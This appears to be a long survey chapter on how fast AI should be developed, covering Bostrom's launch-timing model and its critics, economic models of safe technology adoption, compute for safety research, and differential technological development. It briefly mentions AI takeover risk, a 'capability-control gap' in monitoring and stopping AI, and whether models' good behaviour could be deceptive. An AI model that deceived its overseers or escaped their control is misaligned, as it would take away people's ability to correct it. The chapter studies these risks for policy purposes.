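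Many people who worry about AI expect safety research to do better than that. Barnett disagrees with them on the facts as well as the ethics. He thinks the risk of extinction is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, partly because he expects technologies to become safer through use. If the total risk were 1 percent, even a delay that removed all of it would be worthwhile only if it lasted less than about 16 months.

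The first argument depends on the second, because if an AI civilisation were worth 1 percent less than a human one, the difference over billions of years would still far outweigh the interests of eight billion people. Barnett therefore has to show that we can't predict whether avoiding an AI takeover would make the distant future better. This is harder to show than it is for housing, because whether human beings still exist is one of the few long-term effects that seem easy to foresee. The forecast of a cure for ageing is also without precedent, although people could check it within decades.

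### Leaving out future people

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting himself up for a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticized. Bostrom could promote the claim that the world should hurry to build superintelligence, then retreat to saying that he only calculated what a person-affecting view would imply. Häggström argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. Bostrom has put off the same analysis with future people included and says he might never do it.

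In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it might deserve some votes in a "moral parliament" of several ethical views, so its implications are worth knowing. His earlier papers explored the implications of the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments make decisions. One commenter objected that he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without qualification, though that paragraph begins by restating that he considers only existing people.

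The researcher Jan Kulveit also objected that people alive today care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They may also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and life to remain understandable, he said. Bostrom answered that AI could help to explain the world, and that a wish for humanity to survive belongs in the analysis he had set aside. Other commenters disagreed about how strong that wish is. One cited plans to store nuclear waste for hundreds of years as evidence that people care about the future. Another doubted that they care much, citing falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, whose participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most direct way.

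Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much longer wait before launch. A commenter changed Bostrom's basic model so that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety progress cuts it by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from about 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the launch risk falls from about 19 percent to 6 percent. The risk can fall this much because waiting somewhat longer than is best for people alive today reduces their life expectancy fairly little.

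Another commenter tested the 97 percent threshold by imagining a launch that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be the same as with a 97 percent chance that everyone dies, but most people would find the offer monstrous. The launch would also leave survivors who could have descendants, so anyone who cares about the future should prefer it to the original gamble. Bostrom replied that the threshold only shows when life expectancy goes up, and doesn't make the risk acceptable. He added that killing people to carry out a lottery may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

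Häggström also criticises the paper for not mentioning consent. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but a launch would endanger even people who objected to it. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. He guesses, without survey evidence, that the average person would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom answered a similar complaint from Kulveit by saying that calculating the consequences of a choice can help whoever ends up making it.

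### Living longer without superintelligence

The case for speed also depends on how many people would die during a delay. A LessWrong commenter complained that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely ordinary medicine is to extend lives over the next 20 to 40 years.

Bostrom also considers a medical breakthrough that gives everyone a life expectancy of 1,400 years even if AGI is never launched. If developers already have AGI with a 50 percent launch risk, the breakthrough raises the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5 percent. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that such a breakthrough would justify more caution, but noted that medical progress has been slow so far. He also hoped that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late.

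### One number for direction

Bostrom's models allow for different lifespans and qualities of life, but in each one a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone the same good future. Once he has chosen that future, waiting can change only one part of the outcome, the chance of catastrophe. The direction of change also includes who controls AI and whose interests it serves. One commenter worried that a few powerful people might control a technically successful AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death.

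Another covered the case where only some people received the longer lives. If everyone else still had 40 years left on average, the threshold would depend heavily on how many people benefited.

| Share of people who get 1,400 years | Average life expectancy after success | Highest risk that raises the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 years | 97% |
| 10% | 176 years | 77% |
| 1% | 54 years | 25% |

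In the last case, 99 percent of people would face the danger and gain no extra years. If institutions used a ten-year delay to raise the share of beneficiaries from 1 percent to 10 percent, average life expectancy after a successful launch would more than triple, even if the launch became no safer. But delay could also make the distribution worse. Bostrom warns that a pause might move AI development into the military, or require such strict enforcement that it pushes the world towards totalitarianism.

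## Does going slower make a new technology safer?

Waiting makes a dangerous technology safer only if something useful happens in the meantime. In Binder's model, the risk of launching AI falls by a fixed proportion every year, whatever people do with the time. In reality, people might learn about the dangers as time passes, because researchers run tests or slow side effects become visible, which economists call learning by waiting. If people instead learn mainly by using the technology, which is called learning by doing, a delay also postpones the lessons. Even when everybody understands a danger, legislatures, schools and companies may need time to adapt to it.

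### A two-period example

The best pace for adopting a new technology depends on how people learn about its harms and whether they can reverse the decision later. Gans (2024) shows this with a two-period model in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*.

Suppose a technology can be used for two periods and brings a benefit of 1 in each period if everyone uses it. There is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period, for a net loss of 3. On average it is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2 a period. If people could never learn more about whether it is harmful, they would use it fully in both periods, for an expected total of 0.4.

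Now suppose people can learn something before the second period. If they learn by doing, their chance of noticing any harm equals the share of people who used the technology in the first period. If they learn by waiting, researchers find any harm by the end of the first period, even if nobody uses the technology. The table gives the best level of use in the first period and the expected value of both periods together.

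| | People can stop using it | People can't stop using it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | full use, worth 1.0 | two-thirds use, worth 0.47 |
| Learning by waiting | full use, worth 1.0 | no use, worth 0.8 |

If people can stop, they lose nothing by starting at once. They gain 0.2 on average in the first period, and in the second they continue only if the technology is safe, which is worth 0.8. If they can't stop and only use reveals the harm, a first-period share of x has a total value of 0.2 + 0.8x − 0.6x², which is highest when x is two-thirds. Waiting is best only if people can't stop and research can find the harm before anyone uses the technology. Even then, waiting beats immediate use only if researchers have more than a one in three chance of finding a harm that exists.

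More pessimistic people may have a stronger reason to experiment. If the chance of harm were 30 percent, the technology would lose 0.2 a period on average, so people who couldn't learn from using it would reject it. But if they could learn by using it and stop if it proved harmful, a full trial would lose 0.2 on average in the first period and gain 0.7 on average in the second.

Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. They work less well when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, a test of an AI tutor can't show how schools will change their exams once every student has one. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a regulator can require a limited trial before deciding whether to allow a full release. Such a trial allows some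 learning by doing while people can still change course.

### Slow adoption of a fast-growing technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines the case for waiting. In its model, a new technology improves faster than the old one and could replace it in every sector. In the paper's numerical example, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, which would strike after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using it at the time could never switch back, and they would suffer yearly damage of one to five times their output. The only way to learn whether the disaster is coming is to wait. After 20 years without one, the chance that it is still ahead falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

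The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. The table, calculated from Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, shows how much of the economy should be using the new technology if it improves by 2.6 or 3.8 percent a year and the old technology improves by 2 percent.

| Years since the start | 2.6% growth | 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|
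| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The better technology should spread more slowly after the first couple of decades, because the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. At the model's discount rate of 4 percent, permanent damage that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71 times the first year's damage. If it grows by 3.8 percent a year, the present value is 500 times the first year's damage. The benefits also grow, but most of them then lie in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of them.

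The result reverses if a disaster would do less damage than the technology does good, and faster growth then favours faster adoption. The timetable also depends on how soon a disaster would become apparent. If that took two years on average instead of 20, the slower-growing technology should spread through the whole economy in about 12 years instead of just over 40.

Acemoglu and Lensman point out that early adoption might teach people how to use the technology safely, a possibility their model leaves out. In the model, the technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. The argument therefore supports slow deployment, but not slowing down research.

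Companies in the model adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could delay them, but a single tax rate for the whole economy can't correct the order in which sectors adopt. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI-written disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until people are more confident that it is safe.

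### Speed limits

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning in one model. They draw a technology's history as a path on a graph. One axis is time, and the other is the technology's level, meaning how far a developer has scaled it up. Some facts emerge only at a high level and others only after enough time. A side effect might appear only when a technology has been at a high level for years. In the model, the level can never go down, so nobody can undo a mistake.

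In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the developer knows at least as much as the regulator but gives harm less weight relative to benefits than society does. The regulator can choose among many policies, including taxes, fixed caps and combinations of them. An adaptive speed limit sets the highest level allowed at each date and adjusts later limits as evidence comes in. To set the limits, the regulator works out which path society would choose with only the regulator's information. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across all the possibilities for what else the developer knows and how much it discounts the harm.

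The proof depends on why a developer would stay below the limit. A developer that cares too little about harm will slow down only if it has bad news or thinks it is worth waiting to learn more. Society cares more about harm, so it gains at least as much from the caution. The regulator therefore only needs to keep developers from going too fast.

In the two-period example, suppose nobody can stop using the technology once they start, and public researchers have a 50 percent chance of finding any harm by the second period. The developer gains 1 a period if the technology is safe, but bears only a third of the net loss if it is harmful. Left alone, the developer would push for full use at once, which is worth 0.4 to society, while a permanent ban is worth nothing. If the regulator bans use in the first period and then allows it unless researchers find harm, the expected value is 0.5. If the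 developer also discovers any harm that the public researchers miss, it will hold back voluntarily, and the expected value rises to 0.8. The regulator is therefore guaranteed an expected value of at least 0.5 without knowing what the developer knows.

Other policies can offer the same guarantee, for instance by also paying a developer to go all the way up to the limit. But the regulator would later do better by cancelling those payments, so the developer might not believe the promise of payment. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers this guarantee and that the regulator never has a reason to abandon.

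The theorem also holds when waiting gives people time to fix a dangerous technology, for example through safety research or new laws. But it assumes a single developer with no foreign rival, and a regulator that can enforce the limit. It also assumes that the developer is too bold, while Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create suggests that some are too timid. A company that kept 2 percent of the benefits and paid for 10 percent of the harm would go too slowly, and a speed limit could not make it go faster.

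How high the limit should be depends on the evidence. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called in an open letter for laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the call was premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems haven't caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. The good outcome is only weak evidence about the risk at the time, because a gamble with a 5 percent chance of disaster usually turns out well. Their point about learning is stronger, since nobody could have studied the later systems without building them.

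### A century in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, and they are concerned with how people and institutions would keep up. To illustrate this, they imagine the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts seven months, and astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

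If everything sped up equally, including thought and conversation, history would follow the same course in less time, as in one of Ord's speed-ups. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each invention before the next one arrived.

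Many institutions also work to fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days in advance. In 2020, its advisory meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. If technology moved ten times as fast, that month would bring as much change as ten months do today, and a four-year presidential term would bring as much as 40 years do.

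The missile crisis fits the second version less well. Faster invention alone wouldn't cut the crisis from 13 days to 31 hours if diplomats still thought and talked at their usual speed. A crisis gets shorter only if the technology sets the deadline, as a missile's flight time does. The comparison is therefore most worrying for weapons and financial systems that act within minutes, and less worrying for laws that a country can pass a year late without disaster.

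MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to speed up unevenly. AI could quickly advance fields that rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, but it would have less effect where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. A dangerous design produced on a computer could therefore arrive years before a treatment that needs clinical trials.

They do not claim that rapid progress would be worse overall. It could bring longer lives and great material wealth, and AI advisers might help people make decisions faster. They conclude that people should prepare, for instance by using AI in government and designing new institutions before they need them. This would let institutions adapt without slowing the technology down.

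### Signs of uneven progress in AI

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also discuss the harms of rapid change in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They think it could make moving workers into new jobs more expensive, as some economists believe happened when Chinese imports to the United States rose suddenly. Regulators and courts could fall behind, and political elites might use a temporary increase in their power to capture institutions. A sudden jump in AI capability would also leave less time to install safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues present these effects as plausible and do not estimate their size.

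Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI is to speeding up its own development without any growth in chips or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, after Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. This implies a gain of 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9 percent, for each point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is too high, which would put the true gain even further below the 15 percent threshold. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the current gain.

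There are already signs of the unevenness that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic in which lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But in a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and executives may overlook small effects. Even so, the gap is so large that AI research has probably changed much faster than most of the economy.

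The slow adoption of AI has mixed effects on safety. It gives most industries time to adjust, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. But AI laboratories adopt AI quickly and use it to speed up the development of more powerful systems. Public experience with AI could then fall further behind the systems that matter most for catastrophic risk.

### Learning from accidents

Barnett and others who favour faster AI development argue that technologies usually become safer through use. Aircraft, cars and anaesthesia became safer as engineers and doctors investigated accidents and fixed their causes. In 1921, about 24 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, compared with fewer than 1.5 in recent years. A government that had banned cars until they were safe would have prevented the experience that led to better brakes, roads and seat belts.

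The first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, shows how use and delay can both help make a technology safer. It entered service in 1952, and in early 1954 two of the aircraft broke up in flight, killing everyone on board. The crashes revealed a fault, but not its cause. The authorities grounded the fleet, and engineers repeatedly pressurized a fuselage in a water tank until the metal cracked from fatigue. The pause and the tests allowed them to correct the fault, and a redesigned Comet entered service in 1958.

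The fault also took more than a year and a half of flying to appear. If the manufacturer had replaced the Comet with a faster design every six months, perhaps no model would have flown long enough to reveal its weaknesses. The argument from use is therefore a good reason to release each generation of AI widely, but it can also be a reason to wait before building the next one.

People can learn from accidents only if they survive them, notice them and trace the cause. Even then, many people can die while the lessons are being learned, as more than three million have on American roads. The lessons come too late if harm takes decades to appear, as it did with asbestos. They are of no use if the first serious accident kills everyone or puts an AI system permanently in control.

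The conditions mostly hold for today's chatbots. Millions of people notice false answers and bad advice, and companies can correct a model within weeks. Barnett points out that models have become better at following instructions and keeping to safety rules, and he sees no evidence that this good behaviour is deceptive. This is evidence that use has helped, but how much it applies to far more capable systems depends on whether the same methods continue to work on them. Gan assumes in his main scenario that safety knowledge gained from one model also protects later ones, and finds that a limit on risk is harder to guarantee if that knowledge loses its value.

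### Hardware that builds up during a pause

Another objection to slowing down is that progress may jump when a pause ends. Factories could keep making chips while laboratories paused, and the laboratories could then use all the new hardware at once. Researchers call this stockpile a hardware overhang. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. At that rate, it would grow 1.8-fold during a six-month pause and 11-fold during a two-year pause. People used to the old systems might then face several generations of progress in a few months.

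The size of the jump depends partly on whether investors keep buying chips that they can't use to train better models. They might, since the same chips can run existing models for paying customers. It also depends on how much progress comes from better algorithms, which researchers might keep discovering in secret or on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many of these improvements help only when developers have large amounts of compute. If so, a pause that also stopped hardware growth would leave a smaller overhang.

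The rules after a pause also matter. If no rules follow a pause, nothing prevents a jump. A limit on the rate of scaling, like the one Koh and Sanguanmoo propose, would continue to apply and spread out the use of the new hardware.

Gan argues that the overhang could even make the climb safer. A laboratory could spend a year on safety research alone. It would then need only an eighth of its compute to repeat the original climb, and could put the rest into safety. This would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research were only about 0.7 times as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. But customers would get nothing for the first two years, and over five years they would lose 13 percent of the value of the laboratory's services. If safety research were as productive as those judgements imply, a wait of seven and a half months could keep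 the risk within Gan's limit, and customers would lose about 4 percent.

### More safety research without a delay

A laboratory can also do more safety research without delaying any new capability if it uses compute that would have served its customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that giving up 11.5 percent of customer services while capabilities are climbing could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. In a version where the risk at full speed is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. For the same loss of services, none of the rules Gan tested that also slowed capability research did better by more than one percentage point.

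Slowing research gives safety researchers more time, but it also prolongs exposure to the models already in use. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes available once the climb in capability ends. In Gan's model, reducing risk by taking compute from customers therefore often involves less loss than slowing research.

Slowing capability research would sacrifice less for the same extra safety if that research uses more than about 64 percent of a laboratory's compute, because cutting its share then causes less delay. One leading laboratory's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. If most of that money goes on capability research, slowing would be the better option there. Slowing also becomes more attractive if society is willing to give up more services, because customers value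 each further unit of compute they lose more highly.

### Is safety research keeping up?

All these comparisons depend on how quickly safety research makes AI less dangerous, but there is far better evidence about how quickly its capabilities grow. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and one recent estimate puts the improvement at tenfold. AI is also contributing more to research. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, the model it tested in April 2026 did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

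Safety has no similar unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines a "capability–control gap" as the difference between what AI can do and what people can monitor and stop, but notes that neither quantity has an agreed measure. Even a widening gap wouldn't prove that control was inadequate, because the safeguards might have started with plenty of margin.

People can at least measure the money and compute that go into safety work. In 2023 OpenAI promised to put a fifth of the compute it had secured by then into research on controlling superintelligent AI, over four years. In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Gan's scenario assumes that safety research normally gets 5 percent of a laboratory's compute. None of these figures measures how much the work reduces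 danger, and some safety research also makes AI more capable.

Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that safety researchers can achieve much more with the latest models than with earlier ones. If so, safety researchers had good reason to want those models sooner. But the models also speed up capability research, and may help it more than safety research. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to make the fastest progress on tasks whose results are easy to check. Researchers can easily check whether a program runs faster, but not whether a model would behave well if it had the chance to seize control.

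Gan shows how much depends on the missing measurement. He considers a regulator that promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent and to delay no capability by more than a year. The most advanced model in his scenario would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the productivity implied by the AI Futures Project's judgements, this would take at least 17 of the 30 available months, using all of the laboratory's compute. If safety research were half as productive, it would take more than 34 months, and the regulator would have to break one of its promises.

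## Can societies change which technologies come first?

Safety research can catch up with AI if AI slows down or if the research speeds up. Differential technological development applies the second approach to technology in general. If only some progress is good, as Ord infers, the rest may be worse than it looks, so it matters whether anyone can advance the good part alone.

### The gap between a weapon and its defence

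The term "differential technological development" comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. Bostrom thought governments probably can't stop a technology with large commercial potential. Imperfect rules may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violators do little harm, but not for tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, where a single breach could be fatal. People can still affect how quickly different technologies develop, and so perhaps their order. Bostrom recommended delaying dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this would mean developing vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors before biological weapons.

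Suppose a new weapon is 10 years away and the defence against it is 14 years away, so the world will have no defence against the weapon for four years. If all research went twice as fast, they would arrive after 5 and 7 years, and the dangerous period would shrink to two years. If the defence alone arrived four years sooner, the dangerous period would disappear without delaying the weapon. If all research went half as fast, the dangerous period would grow to eight years.

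Bostrom used similar reasoning to argue for developing superintelligent AI early. He expected superintelligence to shorten the time between dangerous nanotechnology and the defences against it, but expected nanotechnology to do little to make superintelligence safer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) objects that AI might help the attackers more. For example, a weapon might take 10 years to develop without AI, and the defence 14. If AI made work on the weapon four times as fast and work on the defence only twice as fast, the weapon would arrive after 2.5 years and the defence after 7, so the gap would grow from four years to four and a half.

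Bostrom restated the principle in his 2014 book. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, this version prioritizes delaying technologies that raise existential risk and accelerating those that reduce that risk, including risk from nature.

### Wisdom as well as technology

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended the idea from inventions to knowledge in general. They defined "differential intellectual progress" as prioritizing ideas that reduce risk over ideas that increase it. For AI, this means making faster progress on the scientific, philosophical and technical problems of safety than on capability.

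Brian Tomasik, whose main concern is preventing future suffering, goes further in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He wants more social science, more philosophy and better institutions for cooperation before AI becomes powerful. He imagines people in the Middle Ages racing to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved along the way, but less than they actually did over the following centuries.

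Tomasik judges economic growth by whether a given increase in output brings more wisdom when it comes quickly or slowly. Suppose AI arrives once the world economy has doubled. If institutions improve by one unit a year regardless of growth, they will be 35 units better when AI arrives if the doubling takes 35 years, but only 10 units better if it takes 10. If they improve in step with output, the speed of growth makes no difference. Tomasik leaves the answer open, because growth also encourages trade and may help keep the peace.

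He is more confident that faster computer hardware is bad, since it leaves less time to prepare and lets more groups afford to build AI. He also warns that if only cautious people stopped to think while others kept rushing for breakthroughs, the cautious would be less likely to build AI first.

### Four kinds of technology

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's brief proposal into a framework for governments and funders. They recommend looking at a whole portfolio of technologies and asking how some could reduce the risks of others. They would delay or halt those that increase risk and give priority to three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter based partly on the same work, defines these three kinds:

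- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful. Carbon capture does this for a coal-fired power station.
- Defensive technologies reduce the harm from a risky technology without changing it. A vaccine against an engineered virus would be one.
- Substitute technologies bring the same benefits with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

The order matters even between a technology and its own safeguards, because safety features often work badly if engineers add them late. In the 1960s the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with electronic locks. Sandberg reports that the military resented the locks and was slow to install them, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

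Larger changes in the order of technologies could have saved far more people. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas after Europeans arrived.

The framework became more modest as its authors revised it. The original version of *Differential technology development* proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. The revised version describes only one way of generating options, which governments should then weigh against other concerns. The published article, Sandbrink et al. (2024), *Risk-sensitive innovation*, also drops Bostrom's term. All three versions depend on someone foreseeing or identifying a technology's effects, and on someone being able to change the timing of its arrival. The authors think that both are sometimes possible.

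### Choosing a safer kind of vaccine

Some vaccines use a modified virus, called a vector, to carry genetic instructions into the body's cells. If a person has already been exposed to the vector virus, their antibodies may destroy it before the vaccine can work. A first dose can also trigger immunity to the vector, which makes it harder to reuse. Researchers have engineered vectors that existing antibodies don't recognise.

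*Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) warns that what these researchers learn about evading immunity could also help someone make a more dangerous germ. It suggests that developers could get the benefit with less risk by using vectors based on animal viruses that few people have been exposed to, or by adding a chemical coating that the virus doesn't pass on when it multiplies. Above all, it suggests that funders could favour mRNA vaccines, which deliver genetic instructions without a virus. These are quick to design, and developing them produces few insights that anyone could misuse.

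This is a substitute technology in Sandberg's sense, and nobody has to ban the riskier one. The best time to choose between them is before the research begins, because scientists increasingly post results online before peer review, and nobody can recall dangerous information once it is public.

A government that stopped funding viral vectors completely would also have fewer options against a natural epidemic. In an outbreak, doctors may need a vaccine that gives strong protection quickly after a single dose, and *Strategic and Technical Considerations in Manufacturing Viral Vector Vaccines* argues that viral vectors are an important tool for this.

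Public money strongly influences which vaccines exist. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* explains that a new vaccine method helps against many diseases, so funders who focus on one disease undervalue it. Suppose a method costs $300 million to develop and saves $40 million on each of ten later vaccines. It saves $400 million in total, but nobody who wants only one of the vaccines would pay $300 million to save $40 million.

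According to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, the US agency BARDA was until recently the main funder of research on mRNA vaccines against viruses, and the world drew on that investment during the Covid pandemic. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. A government can therefore change which technologies come first, either by funding one or by withdrawing its support. By Musunuri and colleagues' reasoning, the mRNA cuts held back the safer option.

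### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published the essay "My techno-optimism" in November 2023. Fortune (2023) presented it as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants to accelerate particular kinds of it. He calls this d/acc, where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential.

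By Buterin's criterion, a technology should make defence easier relative to attack without giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two requirements belong together because, where attack is easy, people either fight or accept a strong ruler who promises to protect them. Free societies therefore do best where defence is easy.

In an interview with Wiblin (2024), Buterin listed four kinds of defensive technology:

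- Large-scale physical defence includes better fortifications and satellite internet that keeps working in a disaster.
- Defence against disease includes air filters, faster vaccines and open-source tests for germs.
- Cyber defence includes better cryptography, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing anything else.
- Defence against false information includes Community Notes, a system that lets users of a social network add corrections to misleading posts.

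Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry sensors that detect the new virus. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when the sensor beeps and stay home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies away. To see how this could work, using made-up numbers, suppose each patient would normally infect three others and clean air halves that to 1.5. If 60 percent of people take precautions that prevent 60 percent of their infections, the number falls by another 36 percent, to 0.96. The epidemic then shrinks without a lockdown, even though 40 percent of people take no precautions.

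Buterin defends each part of the programme by describing what happens without it. Decentralised acceleration that ignores defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe or of a "protector" who takes permanent control. Defence under central control makes the central authority a danger, and his example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. Defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and lets whoever cheats on the slowdown get ahead.

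D/acc therefore favors speed, as accelerationists do, but also chooses a direction. Buterin wants protective technologies to come sooner, without holding back most of the others. He adds that many defensive tools have other uses. For example, research on viruses that persist in the body might help against Alzheimer's disease as well as long Covid.

Buterin considers the reply from AI safety researchers the most compelling response to his first essay. They argued that the world could build all these defences if it had half a century to prepare. But if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, accelerating the good technologies isn't enough, and someone also has to slow down the dangerous ones. Buterin had no specific proposal for doing that in 2023, but in 2025 he made two, one involving liability and the other a way to cut the world's computing power.

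### How economists would steer innovation

Economists have studied the direction of innovation for decades, mostly with dangers other than AI in mind. In models of directed technical change, companies do research where they expect the most profit, which depends on prices, market size and how advanced each technology already is. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues applied these models to pollution in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). Suppose a successful project raises any technology's productivity by 10 percent. If the dirty technology has a productivity of 100 and the clean one 20, the same effort adds 10 to the first and only 2 to the second, so companies keep improving the dirty one.

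A carbon tax and research subsidies can shift innovation from dirty technology to clean technology. If the clean technology is a good enough substitute, the subsidies can end once it has caught up, because companies will then choose to develop it without them. Waiting makes the switch more expensive, since the dirty technology gets further ahead. The result applies best to choices between substitutes, such as developing mRNA vaccines instead of viral vector vaccines. It applies less well to AI safety research, which usually adds something to a powerful model instead of replacing it. Safety research might therefore need support indefinitely.

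In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology does not automatically make most people better off, and that powerful people often choose its direction to suit themselves. They want AI that makes workers more productive instead of AI that mainly replaces or monitors them. One of their remedies is to tax work and machines more equally. They point out that the United States taxes labour at more than 25 percent but equipment and software at only about 5 percent. At those rates, if a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same work costs $110, the company pays $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the machine, so it automates the job even though the machine uses more resources.

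In *Steering Technological Progress*, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that innovations that are good for workers tend to raise demand for labour, especially from people with low incomes. Steering technology towards such innovations is most valuable where the welfare state compensates the losers poorly. As technology lowers the value of labour, steering at first becomes more important, but past a certain point it does less good than redistributing income. If AI could eventually do most jobs, the case for steering it to support demand for labour would therefore be temporary.

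These economists agree with Bostrom that people can choose the direction of technology, but they don't share his goal. An AI system could raise wages and also help someone make a weapon, so governments would need to check for both effects.

### Paying for protection

Governments can pay for research in advance (push funding) or promise to buy the result (pull funding). There is good evidence that pull funding works. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that when US policies enlarged the market for vaccines against certain diseases, the number of clinical trials of new vaccines against those diseases rose about 2.5-fold.

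Early buyers can bring down the price of a technology, as they did with solar panels. The price of a panel has fallen by about 20 percent each time the total number sold has doubled, so ten doublings cut it to roughly a ninth. Sandberg considers solar power a better model than the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings, which used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during an arms race.

Some recent programmes apply the idea to AI:

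- DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a contest with prizes of $29.5 million for software that finds and repairs security flaws by itself. In the final in August 2025, the entries found 54 of 70 planted flaws and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted.
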